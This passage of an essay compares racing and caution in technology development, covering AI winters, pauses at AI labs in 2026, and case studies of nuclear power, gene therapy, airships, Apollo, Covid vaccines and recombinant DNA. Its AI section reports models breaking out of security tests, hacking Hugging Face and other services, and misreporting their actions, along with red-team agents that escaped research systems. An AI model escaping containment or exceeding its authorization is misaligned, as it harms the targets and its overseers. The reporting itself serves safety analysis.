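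Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that their conclusion can fail if policy is bad enough, or if acceleration itself adds to the total risk. For example, if the danger comes from switching on each new AI system for the first time, developers face the same number of dangerous moments at any speed, and haste may make each one worse. The argument is therefore stronger for a field that speeds up while keeping its safety standards than for a race that gains speed by dropping them.

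### The AI winters

AI research has been through two funding collapses, which researchers call AI winters, and neither followed an accident. Histories of the field usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 to 1993.

Overpromising played a large part in the first AI winter. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Eight years later the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and found that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One reason he gave was that programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Britain then ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities.

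In the United States, a committee had already reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government largely stopped paying for it. In 1969, Congress required military research to have a direct military purpose. This hurt AI because much of its money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had been generous with open-ended grants.

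The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers had promised DARPA too much, fallen short, and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal. Competition for grants could easily produce this pattern, because a modest applicant loses to one who exaggerates.

Money returned to AI in the early 1980s, partly because of an international race. Japan announced a large programme to build "fifth-generation" computers, and the United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own. Meanwhile, companies bought expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

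That boom ended for several reasons. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. New managers at DARPA cut AI spending, and Japan's programme ended without reaching its most ambitious goals. Inflated expectations made the decline worse, but cheaper general-purpose machines would have ruined the makers of specialised ones anyway.

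Suppose each of the two AI winters stopped all progress for six years. The field would then have lost 12 of the 70 years between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, and 2026, leaving 58 years of progress. A cautious field that avoided both winters would have got just as far by 2026 at about 83% of the speed. If research continued at half its usual pace during the winters, the cautious field would have needed about 91%.

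Even half pace may be too pessimistic for the first AI winter. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (2023) that the AI community kept growing through the 1970s despite the well-known funding cuts. The cuts fell mainly on particular countries, agencies and methods, so work never halted across the whole field.

Making fewer promises doesn't slow research directly, but it may bring in less money. Suppose a race produces a boom in which researchers do 8 units of work a year for six years, followed by a winter in which they do 2 units a year for another six. They complete 60 units in twelve years, as many as they would have with steady funding for 5 units a year. The cycle slows research overall only if the winter takes away more work than the boom added.

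### The stops of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google during security tests.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results) on its latest models intended for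 release.

OpenAI held its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI gave no start date for the hold, but if it began when the company announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Part of the delay was due to OpenAI's separate finding that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

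Anthropic went through a similar period after three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

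OpenAI's second training pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the other work restarted on 1 October.

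| What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and work on products for customers |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, possibly five and a half weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | Training outside those environments |
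| Training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Security testing and work with less capable models |

These pauses did not stop the field. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. It later emerged that Anthropic had also paused some training, but neither company stopped everything.

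OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, though no accident had forced it to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the shelved model would have come out, but they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI claimed that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The delay to AI progress may be shorter than the delay to customers, because OpenAI's researchers could have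 kept learning from the shelved model.

### Did caution fail, and did anyone learn?

Some of these incidents were probably preventable. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which its models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such work with models at or above a certain capability level. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two problems in how its models reasoned and behaved, as quoted in ITPro's account of the company's August post, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

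But OpenAI's September incident came weeks after the company had tightened its network controls, and Anthropic admits that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Careful developers can still have accidents, so caution may cut the accident rate by less than the assumed three-quarters.

The companies did learn something. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour behind its incidents, including an impossible hacking challenge in a badly configured environment. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents reached the live internet by combining several weaknesses, some previously unknown, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program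 for compressing data, so the repair also helped people outside AI.

What OpenAI learned makes another accident of the same kind less likely, which favours the racers in the formula. But some of it came from tests rather than the accident, and a cautious company could have run the same tests without waiting for an accident.

### Do stops of weeks come near the break-even point?

In the main example, racing is slower only if each halt delays the whole field by about 1.8 years, or 95 weeks. The longest halt with a known end date lasted perhaps five and a half weeks, about one-seventeenth as long, and covered only part of one company's work.

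Short halts could still make racing the slower route if they happened often. If s is 0.8 and caution prevents three-quarters of accidents, racing becomes slower once halts add about 0.36 years to each year of work. Five-week halts of the whole field would reach that level if they happened between three and four times per year of work.

OpenAI's most advanced training briefly did worse than this. Its two pauses took up 25 of the 72 days between 21 July and 1 October, so the company lost about 0.53 days for each of the 47 days it worked. If the entire field had lost time at that rate every year, the cautious route would easily have been faster. But over the first eleven months of 2026, the same 25 days come to only 0.08 days lost per day of work.

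The loss to the field was much smaller. If OpenAI does a quarter of the field's research and each pause stopped half of its work, the field lost only about 0.05 days per day of work even in those ten weeks, roughly an eighth of the break-even level. An equal loss at Anthropic would bring the total to about a quarter of that level. Developers may have made up some of the time afterwards, since the pauses didn't stop anyone from building data centres.

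The pauses were still expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that cost will continue, because monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

Ongoing monitoring may cause only a modest delay, though. If it takes a tenth of a laboratory's computing power, and the supply of computing power grows fivefold a year, the laboratory runs about 24 days behind where it would otherwise be. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this delay occurs only once, so it reduces average speed over a ten-year project by less than 1%. If monitoring alone prevented three-quarters of accidents, it would save time even if each accident halted the field for only about 16 days.

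So avoiding stops that last weeks can justify, on grounds of speed alone, precautions that slow a field slightly, but not precautions that slow it by a fifth. In practice, the slowdown from caution is probably somewhere between the two. It includes work lost when engineers are moved from other projects, as well as voluntary delays. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, though no accident had prompted the delay.

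The accidents haven't caused funding to collapse either. KTVU reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, less than four months after it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. Investors evidently did not expect the incidents to stop the industry for long.

An accident would have to frighten investors or governments in most of the countries that develop AI for years to make racing slower than a kind of caution that itself causes long delays. An AI-assisted attack that killed many people might lead to bans on large training runs, much as accidents held back nuclear power, airships and gene therapy. A ban in only one country would have to last longer to have the same effect. If American laboratories do half the field's work and never make up the lost time, an American ban would have to last more than about three and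 a half years.

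## What happened to technologies that were rushed?

This section covers five cases in which developers were under strong pressure to hurry from a rival, a deadline or impatient investors, and skipped or overlapped steps they would normally have taken in order. The cases were chosen regardless of how they ended, because choosing by outcome would assume the answer. If developers rushed 100 technologies and ten stalled after an accident, for example, someone who collected famous stalls would find those ten, miss the other 90, and might conclude that rushing nearly always backfires.

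The five cases are still an imperfect sample because all of them are famous, and rushed projects that succeed without incident seldom become famous. Five cases are also too few to estimate the accident rate in the setback formula, but they are enough to check whether accidents caused the delays that people blame on them.

How much time rushing saves or loses depends on what would have happened otherwise. A 20-year gap after an accident counts as 20 lost years only if the technology would have kept advancing without the accident.

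### Nuclear power

In the early 1950s the US Navy developed light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, because it wanted nuclear submarines as soon as possible. Robin Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this work gave light water a large head start when a market for civilian nuclear power appeared. By the time other designs were ready, light water was entrenched, even though experts thought it inferior.

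A head start matters because each plant makes the next one of the same design cheaper. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a better design costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 20%. The eighth light-water plant then costs about 51. The eighth plant of the better design would cost about 46, but no utility wants to pay 90 for the first one.

Light-water reactors might not have become the standard if nuclear power had developed more slowly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed set to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and light water was chosen for largely non-technical reasons. Britain and France promoted a gas-cooled design for 15 years, but light water dominated the world market by the end of 1975, according to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

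The commercial rush came in the 1960s. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete nuclear plants at fixed prices to stimulate the market, and lost a lot of money on them. American utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Some had a capacity of more than 1,000 megawatts, around four times that of the largest commercial light-water plant running in the country at the time. Manufacturers were selling scaled-up designs before anyone had much experience operating the smaller ones.

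*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) tracks construction costs per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest, in seven countries that built 58% of the world's power reactors. At first, American costs fell by about 23% with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity, but later they rose by about 94% with each doubling. Lang's summary, *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s* (2017), dates the reversal to 1967.

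That was 12 years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. American orders also fell before the accident, from about 40 reactors in 1973 to four in 1975. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, points out that orders had dried up five years before Three Mile Island. Worldwide, construction starts peaked in 1976. The capacity entering service each year kept rising until 1985, but utilities had ordered those plants long before.

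Lang dates each reactor by when construction began, but counts everything spent until completion. A reactor begun in 1972 and finished in 1985 therefore appears in the data as an expensive reactor of 1972, even though its cost includes complying with rules that regulators wrote after the Three Mile Island accident. Lovering and colleagues, who collected the figures, looked separately at American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Costs roughly tripled even among these, so the accident can't have started the rise.

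Lang doesn't study the causes of the turn, but suspects that many of them stemmed from public concern about safety and the rules that followed. The rush could have caused this concern. Regulators had to write rules for large reactors while builders were already working on them, and a new rule could force changes to a half-finished plant. If so, rushing slowed nuclear power through redesigns rather than an accident.

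The main rival explanation is economic. American electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, doubling every decade, and utilities ordered plants expecting this to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, demand barely grew for two years and then grew much more slowly than before. High interest rates made matters worse, especially for nuclear plants, which are expensive and slow to build. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which fear of radiation can't explain.

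Other countries also hurried but didn't stall in the same way. After the oil shock, France ordered light-water reactors in large batches, and by 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Its costs rose by 28% for each doubling of world capacity, compared with 94% in the United States. South Korea began building in 1972, and its costs have fallen by 33% for each doubling of world capacity, or 12% for each doubling of its own. Both countries mostly built light-water reactors, so an early commitment to light water can't explain the American stall by itself.

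Three Mile Island and Chernobyl probably deepened and prolonged an existing stall in nuclear power. American regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year after Three Mile Island, and utilities abandoned many plants under construction. No American utility ordered a new reactor between 1978 and 2008. After an explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990.

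Lang estimates that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does if the early trends had continued. This is better read as an upper limit on the savings. It implies an American construction cost of $349 per kilowatt in 2015, when the actual cost was $3,881, and his fastest scenario implies $89 in France. Costs rarely keep falling at a constant rate through so many doublings of capacity, because plants still need materials and labour. Some of the early fall may also have come from discounts, since manufacturers sold the first large plants below cost.

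The stall was long, though. Lang notes that the world was adding nuclear capacity more slowly in the mid-2010s than in 1972. AI Impacts estimates that some countries accept net losses of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by resisting nuclear power. Interest has since returned. *Non-Economic Matters Involved in Future Nuclear Deployment* (Deutch, 2026) reports that about 440 reactors are operating and 33 nations have pledged to triple nuclear power by 2050.

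In February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in New Delhi that the head of an AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) covers a related warning from Russell that the race could risk human extinction.

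The claim about regulation fits the nuclear record fairly well. Governments agreed on a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, and a broader convention on nuclear safety followed in 1994. But reactors already under construction still came into service, and the world's nuclear output grew by more than half between 1986 and 2000. Even the Chernobyl plant kept producing electricity until 2000. A similar AI disaster might lead to treaties and some national bans while most AI development continued.

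### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually carried by a disabled virus. Doctors began the first trial for an inherited disease in 1990, and dozens more followed within a few years. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene Therapy's Tragedy* quotes James Wilson, who ran the best-known gene therapy institute of the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania. Wilson later attributed this "premature expansion" to four pressures. He said that the theory was very simple, patients were desperate, enthusiastic scientists got uncritical press coverage, and biotechnology companies could make money from promises without results.

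In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder called OTC deficiency, took part in a safety trial at Wilson's institute. People with the disorder can't properly clear ammonia from their blood, but Gelsinger controlled his ammonia levels with diet and medication. In the trial he received a modified cold virus, had a massive immune reaction, and died 98 hours after the dose.

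*Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) describes thin oversight. A quality team of at most seven people covered up to seven trials, and a single research nurse might oversee three. Some revisions of the protocol contained as many as 54 changes, and the team didn't report all of them properly. It also delayed telling regulators that monkeys had died after high doses in a separate cancer project. Gelsinger's ammonia level fluctuated around the limit for joining the trial, and the protocol didn't specify when it had to be below that limit.

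Wilson had also founded a gene therapy company and owned stock in it. The university had made him give up royalties and a formal role at the company, but he concludes that no such arrangement could have removed the suspicion of bias.

The trial was rushed mostly because it tested the approach on people before scientists understood how the immune system would respond. It was cautious in other ways. The doctors took almost two and a half years to treat 18 volunteers, starting with very low doses. The highest dose was one-seventeenth of the dose that had severely harmed monkeys, and the team used a newer virus that seemed safer. The volunteer treated just before Gelsinger received the same dose as he did and had only a fever, flu-like symptoms and some temporary changes in her blood tests.

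Wilson says the earlier data didn't predict Gelsinger's reaction. He also said in Scientific American's *Gene therapy* in 2009 that he wouldn't have gone ahead if he had asked whether the worst case would be acceptable. The magazine reports that several earlier volunteers had suffered severe liver reactions, but Wilson's article describes the first five groups as free of serious adverse events. If Wilson is right that no one could have foreseen the reaction, better paperwork might have spared the field much of the scandal without saving Gelsinger.

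After Gelsinger's death, the American drug regulator, the FDA, barred the institute from running human trials, and several other agencies and both houses of Congress opened investigations. Research in the field continued, and in 2000 French doctors reported the first clear success, in children born without a working immune system. Then came a second major setback. Some of those children developed leukaemia because of the treatment, and in January 2003 the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used a similar method.

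The FDA approved its first gene therapies in 2017, about 18 years after Gelsinger died. One of them, Kymriah, modifies a patient's immune cells outside the body to attack leukaemia. Another, Luxturna, delivers a gene into the eye to treat an inherited form of blindness. China had already approved a gene therapy in 2003, and Europe had approved one in 2012.

The gap was almost as long for Gelsinger's own disease. Researchers were only proposing the first new trial in 2016, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Nature editorial* (2016). That treatment has helped some patients without serious safety problems, and the Center for Genetics and Society presents the trial as a sign of the field's recovery. Doctors in another trial have since treated a baby boy with the disease, according to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *First patient treated with groundbreaking gene therapy trial* (2025).

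Some of this wait would have happened even without the scandal, because the field needed better carriers. Wilson's team suspected that proteins in the cold virus's outer shell had triggered the immune reaction. The virus needs those proteins to work, so scientists couldn't fix the problem by changing its genes and needed a different virus. By 2009, Wilson's laboratory had found 120 viruses related to a gentler type and had given them to 700 researchers. The later trial for OTC deficiency uses a virus of this type, according to SCGE's *Clinical Study of DTX301 AAV-Mediated Gene Transfer for Ornithine Transcarbamylase (OTC) Deficiency*.

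Researchers elsewhere were having trouble with carriers too. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2011) describes how the first viruses were inadequate for delivering genes inside the body, while early successes in animals raised expectations far beyond what the science supported. Crystal (2009), in *Translating Stem Cell Therapy to the Clinic*, warned stem cell researchers that getting genetic medicines to patients is "a lot harder than it looks". Wilson thinks the field was heading for difficulty anyway, and calls the death "a precipitating event". His judgement deserves some caution because it also makes his own trial seem less important.

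Luxturna's history gives a rough idea of how long the scandal might have delayed treatments. Researchers used the same approach to restore sight in dogs in 2001, began treating people in 2007 and won approval in 2017. If moving from dogs to people would otherwise have taken two years, the more cautious climate delayed this treatment by about four years. Technical work probably took up some of that time, so the delay may have been shorter.

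The death may also have saved some time by directing money and attention towards better viruses. If other teams had kept testing the same cold virus in the liver, they might well have seen the same reaction. The rush had saved little time, since a year or two of extra laboratory work and staff would have moved the start of the trial only from 1997 to 1998 or 1999.

### Airships

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, warned in February 2026 that the race to bring AI to market could lead to a disaster like the burning of the airship Hindenburg. He thought such a disaster "very plausible" because companies are under enormous commercial pressure to release promising technology before testing it properly, as The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports. One reason to expect failures is that current systems sound confident but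 have no sense of the limits of their knowledge, according to the Royal Society's announcement of his lecture, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026).

Britain's R101 is the clearest example of a rushed airship. In the 1920s the British government set up a contest between two airships meant to link the empire, the privately built R100 and the government's own R101. The R101 turned out too heavy, so engineers cut it in half and added another section to hold more gas. The air minister, Lord Thomson, wanted to fly it to India and be back in time for an imperial conference in October 1930. The R101 left after one test flight in its new form, without a full-speed trial. It crashed in France that night, killing 48 of the 54 people on board, including Thomson.

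Britain then gave up on airships and scrapped the R100, which had flown to Canada and back that summer. Hurrying had saved weeks, or at most a few months. It is hard to attribute the timing of the decision to anything else, though money was also short during the Depression.

Germany continued flying passenger airships for another seven years. The Hindenburg carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, filled with flammable hydrogen because the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and restricted exports. On 6 May 1937 it caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. Newsreels showed the fire to audiences around the world, and no airship has offered regular passenger service across an ocean since.

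Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships by then. The American airline Pan Am had been flying passengers across the Pacific since October 1936. In June 1939 it began carrying them across the Atlantic in the Boeing 314, a flying boat that cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour, compared with about 125 for the Hindenburg. Its speed let it make more trips than an airship, and it needed a far smaller ground crew. Airships would probably have lost most of their passengers during the 1940s even if the Hindenburg had landed safely.

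The length of the delay depends on whether the goal was airship travel or any air travel across the Atlantic. Passenger airships never recovered from the Hindenburg fire in May 1937, but travellers could cross by aeroplane from June 1939, about two years later. Pan Am was already developing its aircraft, so the fire may not have changed when the aeroplane service began.

Wooldridge's comparison therefore depends on what would replace the AI systems that failed. If a disaster discredited chatbots and customers turned to another kind of AI that was nearly ready, the field might lose little time. If no good substitute existed, customers might stop using AI for years, or they might forgive the failures because they had no alternative. flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* objects that AI already fails constantly without much reaction. Investors kept funding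 AI companies after the break-ins of 2026, which is some evidence for that view, although nobody died in those incidents.

### Apollo

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person into space in April 1961. President Kennedy responded by asking for a space project that the United States could win, and in May 1961 he set the goal of landing someone on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's earlier long-term plan had scheduled a crewed landing for some time after 1970, and President Eisenhower had declined to pay for one.

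NASA saved time in several ways. It chose to send a small lander down from a spacecraft in lunar orbit, which required only one large rocket per mission and no space station. It tested all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on the first flight, instead of one at a time. It put a crew on the rocket's third flight, in December 1968, and sent them around the Moon, even though engines had failed on the second flight. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4% in 1966.

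Haste contributed to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen and contained flammable materials, and the crew couldn't open the hatch quickly. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968. That halt of about 1.7 years is close to the break-even figure in the main example of the setback formula, but most of it didn't delay the Moon landing. Engineers still had to finish the Saturn V and the lander, and neither had flown when the fire happened. The redesign may have prevented a worse accident on the way to the Moon.

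Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, just over eight years after Kennedy set the goal. The Soviet Union also rushed, but its expensive Moon program failed. A cosmonaut died in April 1967 on the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft with known faults, and all four launches of the Soviet Moon rocket failed.

The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. No crew went near it again until 2026, when four astronauts flew around it on Artemis II without landing. If the aim was a lasting human presence on the Moon, the space race hadn't achieved it after more than half a century.

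The space historian John Logsdon argues that Apollo was a dead end for human exploration and, on balance, harmed the space programme that followed. Its hardware suited a quick victory, with single-use rockets and a lander that could keep two people alive for about three days. A slower programme might have built a space station and reusable spacecraft first, then used them to travel to the Moon many times. Apollo also left NASA with a large workforce and expectations that later budgets couldn't support.

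But a slower programme might never have gone to the Moon. Kennedy's advisers justified the cost by pointing to the Soviet Union, and nobody had a comparable reason for a gradual programme. NASA's budget began to fall in 1967, before the landing, and NASA stopped production of the Saturn V in 1968. The budget fell because the United States was winning and had other things to pay for, including the Vietnam War. No accident caused the 53-year gap. The explosion that nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970 may have made President Nixon more nervous about further flights, but NASA had already cancelled one mission by then.

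Apollo could have delayed lasting spaceflight only if governments would otherwise have funded a patient programme for decades. The space stations that followed show that such funding is possible, since people have lived continuously on the International Space Station since 2000, but also that governments were content to stay close to Earth. It therefore seems more likely that Apollo brought the first landing forward by many years and had a fairly small effect, in either direction, on when people would settle on the Moon.

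Apollo's ending also suggests that when rivals fund research mainly to beat each other, the money can disappear as soon as one of them wins. AI companies face less of this risk because customers pay for their products and no single achievement like the Moon landing would end the contest. But companies whose funding depends on being first to AGI could still lose it if a rival gets there first.

### Covid-19 vaccines

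The developers of Covid-19 vaccines were racing each other and the virus. Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on 10 January 2020. The American company Moderna designed a vaccine within days and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months after the sequence appeared. The fastest vaccine developed before then, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

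Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next. They test on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then tens of thousands, and build factories only once the vaccine looks likely to work. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccine developers overlapped these stages. Pfizer and BioNTech moved from their first small trials to the main one within about three months, and both they and Moderna started manufacturing doses before they knew the results. The FDA reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks, compared with about ten months for an ordinary review.

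This put money at risk more than patients. Governments paid in advance for hundreds of millions of doses, which they would have thrown away if the vaccines had failed. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six main vaccines. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of all six failing was less than 2%, compared with 50% for a single vaccine. Some of the money went to slower or weaker vaccines, and leaving them out could have saved billions of dollars, but nobody knew in advance which ones they would be.

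The companies developing COVID-19 vaccines still ran the main trials. Pfizer's involved about 44,000 people and Moderna's about 30,000, and half of each group received a placebo. The FDA also insisted on a median of at least two months of safety data after the last dose. In September 2020, nine companies publicly promised not to seek approval without results from a large trial, though they kept competing to finish first.

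Russia approved its Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, in August 2020, before the main trial had begun and almost four months before Britain approved Pfizer's. But Russia still had to make the doses, and mass vaccination in Moscow began only on 5 December, three days before Britain's, so Russia gained almost nothing by approving the vaccine early. Only about a third of Russians were fully vaccinated by October 2021. Many Russians distrusted the government anyway, so the early approval may explain only a little of the low vaccination rate.

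Several vaccine trials paused for safety reasons. AstraZeneca paused its American trial for nearly seven weeks after a volunteer fell ill, and Johnson & Johnson paused its own for 11 days. Neither pause delayed the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines, which used a different method. Because companies were pursuing several approaches in parallel, trouble with one didn't stop the others. Pan Am could likewise continue its work on airplanes while Germany gave up on airships.

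Two advantages that more money couldn't have provided also sped up the Covid-19 vaccines. Infections were so common that the main trials needed only a few months to show whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer's final analysis required about 164 cases among its volunteers, and a trial of the same size for a disease ten times rarer would have taken far longer to reach that number. Scientists had also spent decades learning how to deliver genetic instructions in a vaccine, and years studying related viruses. The eleven months this took are therefore a poor estimate of how quickly determined people could develop a vaccine against an unfamiliar disease.

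By publishing the virus's sequence, Chinese scientists saved perhaps two or three weeks of vaccine development. Those weeks were valuable in a pandemic, but data sharing probably helped less at the start than people often assume. Foreign laboratories could soon have obtained the virus from infected travellers anyway. Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January, the United States had one by 21 January, and Australian scientists had grown the virus by the end of the month.

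Research shared before the pandemic mattered more. By 2017 American researchers had published a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna, Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson used it in their Covid vaccines. AstraZeneca's vaccine and Sputnik V worked without it, so the design probably did more to improve the leading vaccines than to speed them up. As in the race to sequence the human genome, rivals moved quickly partly because much of what they needed was already public.

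### Time saved and time lost

The amounts of time saved are rough estimates unless a dated earlier record or plan exists. Confidence refers to the claim that the rush, or an accident it produced, caused the delay.

| Technology | Time the rush probably saved | Time lost afterwards | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Perhaps five to ten years of construction | 30 years without a new order | Low for the accidents, which came after costs and orders had turned; moderate for scaling up too quickly |
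| Gene therapy | A year or two for one trial | Up to 17 years for Gelsinger's disease; perhaps four or fewer for other treatments | Moderate that his death caused some delay; low that it caused most of it |
| Airships | Weeks or a few months for the R101 | Passenger airships never recovered; at most two years for flights across the Atlantic | High for the end of the British programme; low for the end of airships |
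| Apollo | Several years at least, and possibly decades | 1.7 years without crewed flights after the fire; 53 years without crews near the Moon | High for the halt after the fire; low for the long gap |
| Covid-19 vaccines | About three years compared with the previous record | Up to seven weeks in single trials, and none for the leading vaccines | High |

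## What happened to technologies developed cautiously or jointly?

The rushed technologies lost time to accidents, redesigns and policy changes. Caution and cooperation can also cause delays, through pauses, slow negotiations and weaker incentives. In genetic engineering, computer chips, fusion power and self-driving cars, researchers and companies held work back for safety or shared it with rivals. The fusion reactor ITER, one of these projects, is 18 years behind its original schedule.

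### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists in California joined genes from different organisms and got bacteria to copy the combined DNA, which is called recombinant DNA. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease, so the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg. Berg had already postponed his own experiment to insert DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium.

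According to *Asilomar Conference*, Berg's committee recommended in 1974 a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a group at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft safety rules, and a meeting of the field. Under the moratorium, the committee asked scientists not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to insert DNA from animal viruses, but most other gene splicing could continue.

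The request for a moratorium appeared in the journal Science in July 1974. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to end the seven-month pause and resume the work under strict safeguards.

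The safeguards lasted longer. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that required riskier experiments to use better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The guidelines still banned a few experiments. NIH began relaxing them at the end of 1978, as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than people had feared, and by the early 1980s most ordinary experiments needed no special approval.

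Commercial work on recombinant DNA began before the rules loosened. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, one of its inventors, co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. Genentech and its partners got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and the FDA approved it in October 1982 as the first recombinant DNA drug, nine years after the first experiments with the technique. Gene therapy, a much harder problem, took 27 years to go from its first trial to its first American approval.

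The guidelines slowed some researchers. The Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert was racing Genentech to make human insulin, and in 1978 his group had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England because the rules required maximum containment for the human gene. Contamination then ruined the result. Genentech faced looser rules because it had built its insulin gene from synthetic DNA. The guidelines may therefore have had more effect on who made human insulin first than on when it was made.

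Without the pause and the guidelines, insulin might have arrived a year or two sooner. A much larger gain is unlikely, because four of the nine years went to clinical trials, approval and scaling up production after the bacteria could make insulin. Research on tumour viruses probably lost more time, since it faced the tightest restrictions.

Admirers of Asilomar often credit it with winning the public's trust. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 and passed none of them, which fits that view. But the publicity also alarmed people. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until February 1977, a halt as long as the scientists' own pause. Cambridge then adopted clear safety rules, and many biotechnology companies later settled there.

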